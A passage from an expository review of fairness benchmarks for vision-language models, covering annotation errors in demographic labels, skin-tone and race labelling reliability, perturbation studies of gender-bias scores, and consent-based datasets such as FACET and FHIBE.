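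The same team found 5,068 pairs of pictures in CelebA that show the same face from the same original photograph, often edited differently. The two labels in a pair should match, but they contradicted each other in 12 pairs for "male", 343 (7%) for "high cheekbones" and 860 for "pointy nose". The company seems to have applied a rule for cheekbones fairly consistently, but not one that other people share.

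Wu and colleagues then checked the 12 attributes on which people agree. For each attribute, two people examined at least 500 pictures with each original value and settled any differences.

| Attribute | Wrong when CelebA says it is present (%) | Wrong when CelebA says it is absent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Beard | 39.2 | 1.2 |
| Bald | 43.4 | 0.4 |
| Necklace | 55.8 | 5.4 |
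| Mouth slightly open | 1.6 | 20.9 |

Some of these may not be errors by the company. The checkers saw only the cropped face, which could leave out a necklace visible in the full picture. Stubble also makes "beard" ambiguous. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) instead used a neural network to flag suspicious labels. It estimates that about 15% of CelebA images, or around 30,000, are mislabelled, with many errors in the "no beard" label.

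The gender labels are good enough for most comparisons, since by the formula above their errors would shrink an 8-point gap to about 7.7 points. The beard labels are a much bigger problem. In the duplicate pairs, 19% of the images have a label for a beard and 44% are labelled male. If all the beard errors were on pictures of men, a perfect beard detector would appear wrong on about 19% of men and no women.

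Blond hair, which Jung and colleagues used to test classifiers on CelebA, is a less extreme case. Their ordinary classifier matched CelebA's labels 95.5% of the time, while the two annotators agreed with each other only 90% of the time, so a classifier can evidently learn one company's standard for what counts as blond. If the doubtful cases were mainly men, part of the large gender gap in that experiment could come from the labels.

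### Skin tone

Many researchers label skin tone instead of race because they consider it more objective. They usually ask annotators to match each person to a scale, such as the six-point Fitzpatrick scale used in *Gender Shades* or the newer ten-point Monk scale. In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) reviewed 50 computer vision papers that labelled skin tone. Only nine described their labelling procedure, analysed uncertainty and reported how many people had each skin tone. Four used racial terms as values for skin tone, such as "Asian-skin".

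The best evidence that annotators can rate skin tone comes from Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*. They photographed 19 people in varied lighting, taking all the photos of each person within four hours so that tanning would not affect the results. The sociologist Ellis Monk, who created the Monk scale, approved the intended value for each person. Twenty-five annotators, five each from India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana, then rated each image.

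The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the people rated. Within regions, it ranged from 0.90 to 0.96 for well-lit images and from 0.82 to 0.95 for poorly lit ones. The median rating was within one point of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people. The intraclass correlation tends to be higher when a sample spans the whole scale, but it was also high, at 0.875 to 0.91, on 86,809 faces from Open Images.

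Ratings still differed between regions. In a smaller test with ten professional photographers, those in India mostly rated one person 3 to 5, while those in the United States mostly chose 5 to 7. An analyst who divided lighter from darker at 5 would group this person differently depending on who did the rating. A one-point error is harmless in the middle of a group but can move someone near the boundary into the other group.

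In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) compared skin tone ratings with measurements from a colorimeter, a handheld sensor that lights a small patch of skin and records its colour. The standard lightness scale runs from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and nearly everyone they measured fell between 30 and 70. About 1,500 people then rated photographs of eight other people, four of whom identified as Black and four as White.

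At the same measured lightness, raters placed the White people about two steps lighter on a ten-point scale. That gap was as large as the effect of a 13- to 18-point difference in measured lightness. Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters all showed the same pattern. The raters' own race had a smaller effect. Black raters chose values about a third of a step lighter than White raters.

By contrast, raters largely corrected for differences between cameras. One camera made faces 21.7 points darker than another, but the ratings changed only as much as they would for a real difference of 2 to 4 points. Eight faces are too few to measure the size of the race effect precisely, but the results suggest that a skin tone label is partly a label of perceived race, which researchers hoped to avoid by using skin tone.

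High agreement among annotators, usually taken as a sign of quality, does not guarantee accurate labels. In an experiment by Barrett and colleagues, 165 annotators in the United States agreed more on pictures with a visible face than on patches of skin. The researchers suggest that a face provides useful context but may also lead annotators to rely on race. If annotators share a bias, seeing the face can make them agree more but label less accurately.

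Zhao and colleagues found no sign that annotators' backgrounds affected their skin-tone ratings in COCO. Pairs of annotators from the same racial group differed by an average of 0.870 points on the Fitzpatrick scale, and pairs from different groups by 0.857. This does not clearly conflict with the other studies, because differences of that size could easily obscure a shift of a third of a step on a ten-point scale.

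Their annotations also show how many people the standard categories leave out. Even with only two skin categories, lighter and darker, the three annotators reached no consensus on 13.9% of the people. Only 8.1% were classed as darker-skinned. If many of the people without a consensus label have medium skin tones, dropping them makes the two groups more distinct than they really are, which could make a gap between them look larger.

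### Racial categories

Categories with the same name can cover different groups of people in different collections. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) compared four collections of faces, FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW, which all have labels for Black, White, East Asian and South Asian people. They trained a classifier on each collection and ran it on the others. The classifier trained on FairFace matched 85.7% of the labels in FairFace and an average of 81.0% in the other three collections. For the classifier trained on BFW, the figures were 90.3% and 72.2%.

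The drop could reflect differences in the faces rather than different ideas of race. To check, Khan and Fu split each collection into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. Classifiers from the same collection agreed with one another slightly more, on average, than classifiers from different collections, despite having less training data. Khan and Fu take this as evidence of conflicting labelling rules, but it is only moderate evidence because classifiers trained on the same collection also share its sources and style of photograph.

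They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Across the four collections, the average was 0.78 for people labelled Black, 0.73 for East Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. They then gathered 27 to 49 faces from each of eight ethnic groups:

| Region | Group with more agreement | Kappa | Group with less agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
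| Africa | Gambian | 0.89 | Ethiopian | 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic | 0.94 | Sardinian | 0.49 |
| South Asia | Bengali | 0.70 | Balochi | 0.35 |
| East and South East Asia | Korean | 0.96 | Filipino | 0.47 |

The samples are small, and the agreement is between classifiers rather than people, but the pattern suggests that the categories work best for people who fit a stereotype. A test's results for "White" people may be a poor guide to how a system performs on Sardinians.

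People also disagree when they label race. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, had two people label 648 images, using seven racial and ethnic categories and an option for unclear cases. The two labelers' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.654. They often disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian.

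### Jobs and activities

Labels for jobs usually record appearance. ImageNet has many categories of people, and *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) describes a task in which workers marked everyone in a picture who looked like a member of a category. The paper does not treat this as a check on what those people actually did. *FACET* (2023) has 52 classes of person, including teacher, soldier, hairdresser and reporter, assigned by expert reviewers. A picture often does not show whether a person holding a microphone is a reporter.

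When annotators guess a person's occupation from a photograph, their guess may depend on the person's gender, which can distort a bias test. Suppose 100 female and 100 male doctors wear scrubs, and annotators label 20 of the women and 5 of the men "nurse". A model that correctly called all of them doctors would be marked wrong on 20% of the women and 5% of the men. A model that shared the annotators' stereotype and made the same mistakes would get a perfect score. Auditors can't fix such labels by looking at the pictures again, because the pictures don't show whether someone is a doctor or a nurse.

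Labels for objects and activities are easier to check, but still contain many errors. Adebayo and colleagues cite an analysis that put errors in COCO at up to 37% of all annotations. They don't break this figure down by gender, so it is unclear whether the errors would hide a gender gap or create one.

Some studies take gender labels from COCO captions, which often specify a gender where none is justified. Zhao and colleagues compared 5,413 of these labels with labels from annotators who looked at the people. The two sets agreed in 66.3% of cases and contradicted each other in only 1.4%. In the other 32.3%, the annotators' labels did not support a single gender, for example because the person was too small or the picture showed both men and women.

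### Labels from another model

Large collections contain too many people for human annotators to label, so researchers often use a classifier to assign each person to a group. *Auditing ImageNet* (2019), an early example, labelled gender with a model that was only 69% accurate for darker-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits from *Gender Shades*, and acknowledged that the resulting labels would be biased.

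If such a model labelled 100 darker-skinned women and 100 darker-skinned men, and got all the men right, it would label 31 of the women as men. By the earlier formula, an 8-point gap would shrink to 6.1 points. The gap could shrink much more if the system under test made errors on the same women. In the extreme case, a gender classifier that made exactly the same mistakes as the labelling model would appear to make none.

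Girrbach and colleagues used a more careful procedure to label almost 200 million people in the LAION-400M web collection. Three VLMs labelled a sample of people, and the researchers mostly kept cases where all three agreed. They trained a classifier on these and used it to label everyone else. It was 97.2% accurate on test images selected in the same way, which are likely to be easier than average. It was 95% accurate on PHASE and 90% accurate on FACET, which both have human labels.

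The researchers attribute the lower figure for FACET to errors in its labels. Several other models disagreed with 10% to 13% of its gender labels, and some looked odd on inspection. The researchers estimate that about 10% of the gender labels are wrong. The models might share some mistakes, so their disagreement with the labels is not conclusive. But if 10% of the labels for each gender are wrong at random, the gender gaps measured on FACET would be about a fifth smaller than the real ones.

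In the check on 648 images, the classifier never labeled a person male when the annotators said female, or the reverse. It did assign a gender to some people the annotators called unclear, and it sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden. Clothing therefore affects some of the gender labels, and a tester who used them could mistake a system's response to uniforms or dresses for a gender gap.

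The 2020 paper *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* examines whether a model that is fair to groups defined by noisy labels is also fair to the true groups. The paper is about training, but the question also applies to testing. Under the earlier formula, a measured gap of zero implies a true gap of zero unless the labels are no better than chance. This no longer holds if the labelling errors depend on clothing, distance or anything else that affects the model's output.

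*Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) proposes using a VLM to find wrong labels. The VLM compares each image with two texts, "a photo of a [group]" and "a photo without a [group]", and the label is treated as wrong if the second text is closer. This method is quick but a poor basis for testing VLMs for bias. If the model associates women with kitchens, it may be more likely to reject the label "woman" for a photo of a woman in a workshop.

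### More annotators and better measurements

Several annotators per picture help with random errors. If three people each mislabel 10% of pictures independently, the majority is wrong for only 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. With two groups of equal size, an 8-point gap would then appear as about 7.6 points instead of 6.4. For ratings on a scale, Schumann and colleagues used the Spearman–Brown formula,

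reliability of k annotators = kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r],

where r is the reliability of one. If r is 0.82, three annotators give 0.93 and ten give 0.98. They recommend ten for difficult pictures, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three.

These calculations assume that annotators make independent mistakes. Averaging their labels would not remove the race effect that Cook and colleagues found, because every group of raters showed it. Recruiting annotators from several regions helps only with biases that differ between regions.

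Many collections keep only the pictures on which annotators agree. Andrews and colleagues point out that this can exclude people who do not fit stereotypes. In COCO, annotators often gave contradictory gender labels to women with short hair. Removing those women would make hair length a better predictor of gender in the remaining pictures, so it would be harder to tell whether a system was responding to hair or to gender. It is better to keep disputed pictures, publish every annotator's answer, and report how the measured gap between groups changes with different ways of resolving disputes.

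A tester who knows how often the labels are wrong can also correct the measured gap by dividing it by 1 − a − b. A measured gap of 6.4 points becomes 8 if a + b is 0.2. If a + b could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, the true gap could be anywhere from 7.1 to 9.1 points, before accounting for sampling error. The correction needs a carefully checked sample, and it gives the wrong answer if the label errors are related to the model's output.

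A colorimeter measures skin colour without raters, but the person has to be present. Calculating skin colour from a photograph is an inadequate substitute. In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021), colorimeter readings formed distinct peaks for people who identified as Black and as White, but lightness values calculated from one set of photographs overlapped substantially between the two groups. Self-ratings are not neutral either. Cook and colleagues found that White people rated their own skin lighter than Black people with the same measured lightness did.

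### Perceived and self-reported labels

Most benchmarks use perceived labels because nobody can contact the people in the pictures. The annotators for *VisoGender* (2023), a benchmark of how models match pronouns to people, judged gender from features such as faces, hair and stereotypical clothing. Schumann and colleagues asked MIAP's annotators to choose "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" or "unknown", and say that only the people themselves can provide their gender identity. Andrews and colleagues report that annotators could not assign an age group to 40.2% of the people in MIAP.

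Andrews and colleagues recommend asking people in photographs for their pronouns, their exact age when the picture was taken and the regions their ancestors came from. FHIBE, a collection made for fairness testing, has self-reported labels. People know their own age and identity better than an annotator does, and self-reporting avoids imposing the annotator's categories on them.

The argument for perceived labels is that a model receives only the picture. A recruitment tool that marks down people who look like women does so because of their appearance, whatever their identity. When a person's identity and appearance differ, a self-reported label is therefore less accurate than a perceived one for testing how a model reacts to appearance. Schumann and colleagues likewise say that the choice of label depends on whether the tester is interested in users' identities or in performance across perceived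 attributes. Generated images can only have perceived labels, because the people in them don't exist and can't report an identity.

This argument is convincing for tests of stereotyping, but it does not settle whose perception should count. Photographers in India and the United States saw different skin tones in the same picture, so annotators should ideally come from where people will use the system. The argument also does not cover harms that depend on identity. If a model describes a trans woman as a man and the annotators make the same mistake, the model's answer counts as correct under perceived labels, and only her own label would reveal the error.

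## What happens to bias scores when backgrounds and objects are altered

In 2025, Hirota and colleagues tested whether features that correlate with gender in common benchmarks affect bias scores. They altered colours, lighting, objects and backgrounds in photographs from four benchmarks and compared eleven models' scores on the original and altered pictures.

### The perturbation experiment

The photographs came from COCO, FACET, MIAP and PHASE. COCO was the smallest set, with 1,568 women and 3,156 men, and FACET was the largest, with 7,009 women and 21,776 men.

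Six of the models answer questions: LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL, InternVL-2.5, mPLUG-Owl3 and EAGLE. They are fairly small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each answered 81 neutral questions about traits, skills and occupations, and the bias score was YGap. The other five models match images with texts: three versions of CLIP and the closely related SigLIP and CoCa. Their bias score was MaxSkew among the top 1,000 images, averaged over five random samples with equal numbers of women and men.

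Hirota and colleagues then altered one feature at a time, at three strengths:

| Feature | Alteration | Weak | Middle | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Random shift in hue, on a scale of 0 to 255 | Up to 10 | 10 to 20 | 10 to 30 |
| Lighting | Random shift in brightness, on the same scale | Up to 10 | 10 to 20 | 10 to 30 |
| Objects | Share of detected objects blacked out | 10% | 20% | 30% |
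| Background | Radius of the blur around the person | 10 | 25 | 40 |

They never blacked out the person, and they kept the person sharp when they blurred the background. They avoided image generators, which could have changed several things at once and added biases of their own.

Human judges looked at 200 strongly altered pictures to test whether the people in them still looked like women and men. Their answers matched the original gender labels at least 99.5% of the time for every kind of alteration. The few mismatches occurred where a blacked-out object hid part of a face. This is good evidence that people can still recognise gender in the altered pictures, but the alterations might make gender easier or harder for a model to recognise.

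The measure of sensitivity is the relative change in the bias score. With M for the score on the original pictures and M′ for the score on the altered ones,

Δ = 100 × |(M − M′) ÷ M|.

A Δ of 50% means the score rose or fell by half its original size. Dividing by a number close to zero gives meaningless results, so Hirota and colleagues left out cases where the original YGap was between -0.005 and 0.005. That removed 5 of the 24 pairings of a question-answering model with a benchmark.

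### Which alterations moved the scores

The table gives the median Δ across all remaining pairings of a model with a benchmark.

| Feature altered | Question-answering models, weak (%) | Question-answering models, strong (%) | CLIP-type models, weak (%) | CLIP-type models, strong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 3.2 | 7.1 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Lighting | 2.1 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Objects | 18.9 | 30.6 | 13.3 | 16.6 |
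| Background | 20.2 | 22.8 | 12.5 | 11.7 |

Altering objects and backgrounds affected bias scores much more than altering colour and lighting. Adjusting the brightness never changed a YGap by as much as 10%. The effects varied widely, and blurring produced the largest. Even the weak blur changed LLaVA-OneVision's score on COCO by 165.84%, and the strong blur changed its score on MIAP by 202.74%. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed Qwen2-VL's score on FACET by 40.98%.

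For CLIP-type models, blurring the background raised MaxSkew in 59 of 60 comparisons, and blacking out objects lowered it in 59 of 60. The largest change was for the smallest CLIP model on PHASE, where strong blurring raised MaxSkew from 0.180 to 0.263. In a single search, that increase would mean the favoured gender's share of the top 1,000 places rose from about 60% to 65%.

The alterations clearly affect the scores, because random instability would not produce such a regular pattern. But the pattern makes it hard to tell which score is closer to the model's response to gender itself. If both alterations only removed a distortion that inflated the score, both should have lowered it, but blurring did not. Blurring may instead make the person easier to see. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), a study of basic abilities in VLMs, found that models recognised the main object best when the background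 was blurred. Blacking out objects might lower MaxSkew by removing gendered items, or by adding black patches that disturb the ranking and leave a more even mix of women and men.

### Large percentages and small gaps

Many of the largest values of Δ start from very small gaps. Below, YGap is in percentage points.

| Model and benchmark | Alteration | YGap before | YGap after | Change in points | Δ (%) |
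|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, COCO | Weak blur | −1.13 | −3.01 | 1.88 | 165.84 |
| Qwen2-VL, PHASE | Weak blur | 3.82 | 4.92 | 1.10 | 28.85 |
| LLaVA-1.5, COCO | 10% of objects | −3.69 | −3.22 | 0.47 | 12.85 |
| Qwen2-VL, FACET | 10% of objects | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 40.98 |

The change of 165.84% amounts to less than two percentage points. Qwen2-VL's Δ on FACET is three times as large as LLaVA-1.5's on COCO, although its score moved by fewer points. In the 19 pairings that Hirota and colleagues kept, no alteration at any strength changed whether the gap favoured men or women.

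Averaging over many questions can exaggerate Δ further. Suppose a model has a gap of +10 points on one question and −9 on another, which averages to +0.5. If an alteration raises the first gap to +12, the average becomes +1.5. Δ is then 200%, even though the first gap grew by 20% and the second did not change.

Small changes still matter when testers use the scores to rank models. Hirota and colleagues report that Qwen2-VL went from the least biased model on FACET to the second most biased after they blacked out objects. Its original lead was tiny, however. Qwen2-VL had a gap of 0.65 points, EAGLE 0.68 and mPLUG-Owl3 0.72, and the ranking left out InternVL-2.5, whose gap was 0.00. With 20% of the objects blacked out, Qwen2-VL's gap was 1.20 points, behind only LLaVA-OneVision's 1.52. (The paper lists a Δ of 2.49% for this alteration, but gaps of 0.65 and 1.20 imply about 85%, so one of the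 figures must be wrong.)

Weak blurring did not change the ranking of the CLIP-type models on COCO. Stronger blurring only swapped models with adjacent ranks, and SigLIP had the highest MaxSkew throughout. The rankings are therefore unreliable for models with similar scores, but the experiment does not show that they are arbitrary.

### Whether a shift reveals a confounder

Hirota and colleagues conclude that current scores often reflect responses to spurious features rather than gender bias. If so, altering a feature that predicts gender well should change the scores more than altering one that predicts it poorly. To test this, they compared Δ with the accuracy of a classifier that predicted gender from each feature alone. The correlation was 0.31 for question-answering models and 0.54 for CLIP-type models, so a linear fit would account for about 10% and 29% of the variation in Δ. They take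 these correlations as partial support and attribute much of the remaining variation to differences between models.

The correlation is hard to interpret because the alterations differ in severity. A brightness shift of 30 on a scale of 0 to 255 is slight, whereas a blur of radius 40 can make a room unrecognisable. Objects and backgrounds were the best predictors of gender, but they also received the most drastic alterations.

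It is fairer to compare the effect of the same alteration across benchmarks. Lighting predicts gender noticeably only in PHASE. On that benchmark, the strong brightness change moved scores by 5%, 7% and 13% for three of the five CLIP-type models, compared with less than 3% for CLIP-type models on the other three benchmarks. Weak blurring moved these models' scores by an average of 26% on PHASE, where backgrounds predict gender best, and by 9% to 13% on the other benchmarks. Both results support the explanation, since scores moved most where the altered feature best predicts gender. The results for objects do not fit it, because objects also predict gender best in PHASE, but blacking them out had a larger average effect on FACET. The question-answering models show no such pattern for lighting or blur.

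The theoretical argument also has a gap. Hirota and colleagues reason that if a feature is unrelated to gender, and altering it preserves its overall distribution, the score should hardly change. A large Δ would then indicate that the feature is associated with gender.

Small random shifts in hue may roughly preserve the distribution of colours, but blurring changes the distribution of backgrounds because it replaces mostly sharp scenes with blurred ones. If women and men appeared in exactly the same mix of scenes, and a model's gap were 2 points with sharp backgrounds and 5 points with blurred ones, blurring every picture would give a Δ of 150% without any confounder. Randomly exchanging backgrounds between pictures would fit the argument better, since it would keep the same backgrounds but break their link with gender. However, cut-and-paste pictures can look unnatural.

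A small Δ is not conclusive either, because a model may still recognise a blurred kitchen, or a kitchen with one pan blacked out, and respond to it as before. The kitchen could then account for the whole gap even though the alteration barely changed the score.

Black patches can also affect a model whatever they cover. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out parts of a picture skewed image classifiers' predictions, even when those parts were random or unimportant. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that grey patches did less damage than black ones. Removing small random squares reduced accuracy faster than removing the most important regions first, so the shape of the patches may also matter. Blacking out equally large patches of wall or sky would help separate the effect of losing an object from the effect of the patch,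 but Hirota and colleagues did not include this control.

### How much scores move by chance

VLMs often give different answers after changes that should not matter. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, made 27 variants of each picture by shifting it a few pixels, adding a border, rescaling it, tilting it or printing a distracting phrase on it. On one set of ordinary questions about photographs, 4% to 9% of the variants changed the answer, depending on the model. Between 23% and 52% of the pictures had at least one changed answer. Larger commercial models were also affected. Shifting the picture by up to 16 pixels changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers.

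*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports similar instability in a newer model, Qwen3-VL-2B. Changes that preserved a picture's meaning altered at least one of the model's answers for about 38% of the pictures.

Changed answers need not move a gap between groups, because changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a harmless edit changes 8% of answers, half of them to "yes" and half away from "yes", regardless of gender. With COCO's 1,568 women and 3,156 men, the typical random change in YGap for one question, measured as a standard deviation, is

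√(0.08 ÷ 1,568 + 0.08 ÷ 3,156) ≈ 0.009,

or 0.9 percentage points. Averaging over 81 questions reduces this to 0.1 points if the changes are independent across questions. If the same pictures change on every question, averaging does not reduce it at all.

On these assumptions, LLaVA-OneVision's shift of 1.88 points on COCO is unlikely to be chance. For FACET, which has more pictures, the corresponding range is about 0.04 to 0.4 points, so Qwen2-VL's shift of 0.27 points could be a real effect or noise. Hirota and colleagues report no noise baseline or confidence intervals for Δ, so their results do not show which it is. Running the models on mirrored or slightly shifted copies of the same photographs would give a baseline for each model and benchmark.

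As a check, Chen and colleagues mirrored portraits that they had edited to change only the face. After mirroring, 91% of the answers about education and 82% of those about salary stayed the same, and the differences between groups did not change significantly. This fits the idea that many individual changes cancel out, although the 95% interval for the salary figure runs from 72% to 89%, which suggests that the check used few pictures.

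### Hiding the person or the background

Another way to measure the influence of the scene is to hide the person and see how much of the gap remains. Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, did this with GLIP, a model that looks for a list of named objects in a picture. Their score compares how often GLIP reports an object that is not there:

bias = Σ |false alarm rate in pictures of men − false alarm rate in pictures of women|,

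where the sum runs over all the kinds of object. GLIP tended to report absent furniture and pets more often in pictures of women, and absent vehicles more often in pictures of men.

On COCO, GLIP's bias score fell from 1.434 with the people visible to 0.967 with their pixels masked, so about two-thirds of it remained. On PASCAL-SENTENCE, a smaller collection, it fell only from 0.763 to 0.664. The outlines of the masked people could account for part of the remaining score, but much of it probably came from the scenes, since a detector is more likely to falsely detect a car in a street than in a bedroom.

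Weng and colleagues also measured a noise baseline. They randomly split the pictures of men into two halves and computed the score as if the halves were two genders, then did the same for women. COCO's baseline scores were 0.278 and 0.359, well below its score of 1.434 for actual gender. PASCAL-SENTENCE's were 0.341 and 0.381, about half its score for actual gender. Because the formula adds absolute differences, chance differences accumulate instead of cancelling, so even a perfectly unbiased model would not score zero.

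Backgrounds do not matter in every task. Ras, Dotsch and colleagues (2019), in *Background Hardly Matters*, trained three networks to predict how viewers had rated the personality of people in YouTube videos. Adding the background to the face made the predictions worse for all three networks, significantly so for two, although the researchers had expected it to help. Earlier studies had found a benefit, but 83% of their test clips came from videos that also appeared in the training data, so the networks could have recognised the videos. Ras and colleagues split the data so that no video appeared in both the training and test sets.

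This result is a reason not to assume that every judgement of personality depends on the room, but it does not contradict the results for LLaVA-OneVision. Ras and colleagues trained networks specifically to match viewers' ratings, and they measured accuracy rather than a gap between women and men. The speakers mostly faced a camera at home, so the backgrounds varied less than in COCO.

Cropping is a simpler remedy than blurring, and the study that introduced the questions behind YGap used pictures cropped to the person. Hirota and colleagues used whole pictures because that is what models usually receive in practice. Their results therefore show how backgrounds affect the whole-picture version of the test, and the original cropped version may be less sensitive to them.

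Chen and colleagues tested cropping on their edited portraits, using the original framing, a medium crop and a close-up. Every group already had the same backgrounds, so cropping could not remove a confounder, but it did change some individual answers. It generally changed their measure of how far each group's answers differ from the answers overall by no more than 0.03, and they describe the pattern as stable. But the gender differences in their main salary test were only about 0.02 to 0.06, so a change of 0.03 is not clearly small. Cropping may therefore affect a measured gap even when the scenes are matched.

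### Reporting sensitivity beside the score

Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing Δ, averaged over several kinds of alteration, beside every bias score. In their example, one model has a YGap of 0.05 and an average Δ of 10%, and another has a YGap of 0.03 and a Δ of 50%. They would consider the first "more reliably unbiased", despite its larger gap.

They also suggest a composite score,

β = bias × (1 + αΔ),

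where α sets how heavily instability counts. They do not propose a value for α, and the choice decides their own example. With Δ written as a fraction and α = 1, the first model scores 0.05 × 1.1 = 0.055 and the second 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.045, so the second still looks better. The first wins only if α is greater than 2.

Multiplying out the formula gives a simpler description:

β = |M| + α|M − M′|.

The composite is the size of the original gap plus α times the change in points. It avoids dividing by a small gap, but it penalises a change towards zero as much as a change away from it. It also doesn't show whether a high score comes from a large gap or an unstable one. Reporting the gap in points before and after each alteration, next to a noise baseline, would be more informative than either Δ or β.

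Some newer models may give too few usable answers to calculate a meaningful gap. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) tried 300 prompts from the benchmark that introduced the YGap questions, counting "unsure" as an unusable answer. GPT-5 gave no usable answer to 97% of the prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 98% and Qwen2.5-VL-32B to 90%. A model that almost always answers "unsure" will have a YGap near zero and an unstable Δ.

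Their alternative is to attach a photograph of a face, present it as the user's own, and ask the model for something unrelated, such as a story about an imaginary person. All 20 models they tested wrote different kinds of characters for different groups of users, such as more mechanics for men and more nurses for women. They also compared one model's vocabulary on close-up faces and on COCO photographs. The vocabulary changed much less between the two sources when the model wrote stories than when it described the pictures. This suggests that backgrounds influence the stories less than the descriptions, but the comparison measured vocabulary, not the gap between women and men.

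Hirota and colleagues recommend reporting sensitivity because they doubt that anyone can build a benchmark without spurious features. They point to the difficulty of labelling and balancing everything in a photograph, and warn that removing every feature correlated with gender could also remove information that a model legitimately needs. Generated images could introduce the generator's biases. Labelling is less of a problem when researchers stage the photographs themselves, because they can put different people in front of the same background.

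## Photographs taken or chosen specially for fairness testing

Many faults of benchmark photographs come from how people collected them, and more careful collection can correct some of these. Researchers who pay people for pictures can recruit underrepresented groups, ask each person's age and pronouns, and record the place, lighting and camera, whereas those who scrape the web get only what users chose to publish and have to guess any missing details. Pictures taken for pay still show real skin and hair in real light, which is the best reason to prefer them to generated ones. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) uses real faces to avoid artefacts and biases from image generators. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) argues that synthetic pictures miss the nuances of real settings.

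### FACET

Meta's FACET, released in 2023, contains 32,000 images with labels for about 50,000 people. Meta's researchers chose the images from an existing dataset, Segment Anything 1 Billion. For each of the 52 classes of person, they searched captions and tags for related words. Annotators then rejected roughly 80% of the candidates. The researchers avoided image classifiers at this stage because a classifier's biases could have skewed the selection. Relying on captions could skew it too, since the search was unlikely to find a nurse if the photograph's caption didn't mention nursing.

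The 165 annotators all passed training and worked in countries including the United States, the Philippines, Colombia and Kenya. Three annotators rated each person's skin tone, each choosing at least two neighbouring steps on the ten-point Monk scale. FACET records how many annotators chose each step. These counts preserve disagreement that a single label would hide. Annotators also labelled hair colour and type, lighting, tattoos, and how much of the person was visible.

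*FACET* measures gaps in recall, the share of people in a class whom a model correctly identifies. CLIP recognised dancers and nurses more often when they were women (by 21.7 and 12.9 percentage points), and gardeners and skateboarders more often when they were men (by 16.4 and 8.8 points). Faster R-CNN, a program that draws boxes around people, located 85.0% of the lightest-skinned people and 80.4% of the darkest-skinned at a fairly strict standard of accuracy.

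Among people labelled as having dreadlocks, the same program located 94.8% of those with lighter skin and 85.7% of those with darker skin. Among people with straight hair, it did slightly better on darker skin, locating 85.6% compared with 84.8% for lighter skin. Light-skinned people with dreadlocks are probably rare in the collection, so the size of the first gap is uncertain. Still, the results suggest that the effect of skin tone depends on other features of the picture, such as hairstyle.

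FACET's classes partly control for activity, because a tester can compare female gardeners with male gardeners. But the two groups may work in different gardens with different tools, and the objects in FACET's pictures do correlate with gender. The gap for nurses may therefore come partly from differences in the scenes. It may also come from the labels, although annotators could assign two classes to someone in scrubs who might be a doctor or a nurse.

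FACET's coverage is also uneven. Annotators saw 67% of the people as more stereotypically male and 21% as more stereotypically female, and gave only about 3% the darkest skin tone label. Roughly half the images come from Europe and 2.8% from Africa. Xiang and colleagues also criticise collections of licensed images, citing FACET, because the people shown often have not given informed consent and are not paid. Researchers still use FACET, and *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) calls it a widely used fairness benchmark.

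### Casual Conversations

Casual Conversations (2021), an earlier video dataset of people who agreed to take part, has 45,186 videos of 3,011 people in five US cities. They gave their own age and gender, and trained annotators judged their skin tone. The second version (2023) has 26,467 videos of 5,567 people in seven countries. Participants also reported their language, location and disability status, and annotators labelled the recording set-up and what each person was doing, second by second.

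Xiang and colleagues point out that people in the second version face the camera, mostly indoors, with only their head and shoulders in view. The videos therefore cannot show how well a program detects someone who is cycling or lying down. This sameness is useful for comparing groups, though, because activity and setting are less likely to vary with gender or age. Rooms, cameras and lighting can still vary, especially between countries.

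Xiang and colleagues compared the variety of images in several collections using the Vendi score, which is higher when the images are less alike. The two versions of Casual Conversations scored 28.7 and 41.9, compared with 86.2 for COCO and 93.5 for FACET. Neither version of Casual Conversations includes videos from Africa.

### Consent and pay in FHIBE

Sony AI's FHIBE (Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark), published in *Nature* in November 2025, is the most ambitious of these collections. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. People submitted up to ten photographs of themselves, including old ones, through companies that recruit online workers. Everyone shown signed a consent form and can withdraw at any time without losing their pay. If someone withdraws, Sony deletes their pictures, tries to replace them with similar ones and tells users to delete their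 copies. Withdrawal can't undo publications or software that others have already produced from the data.

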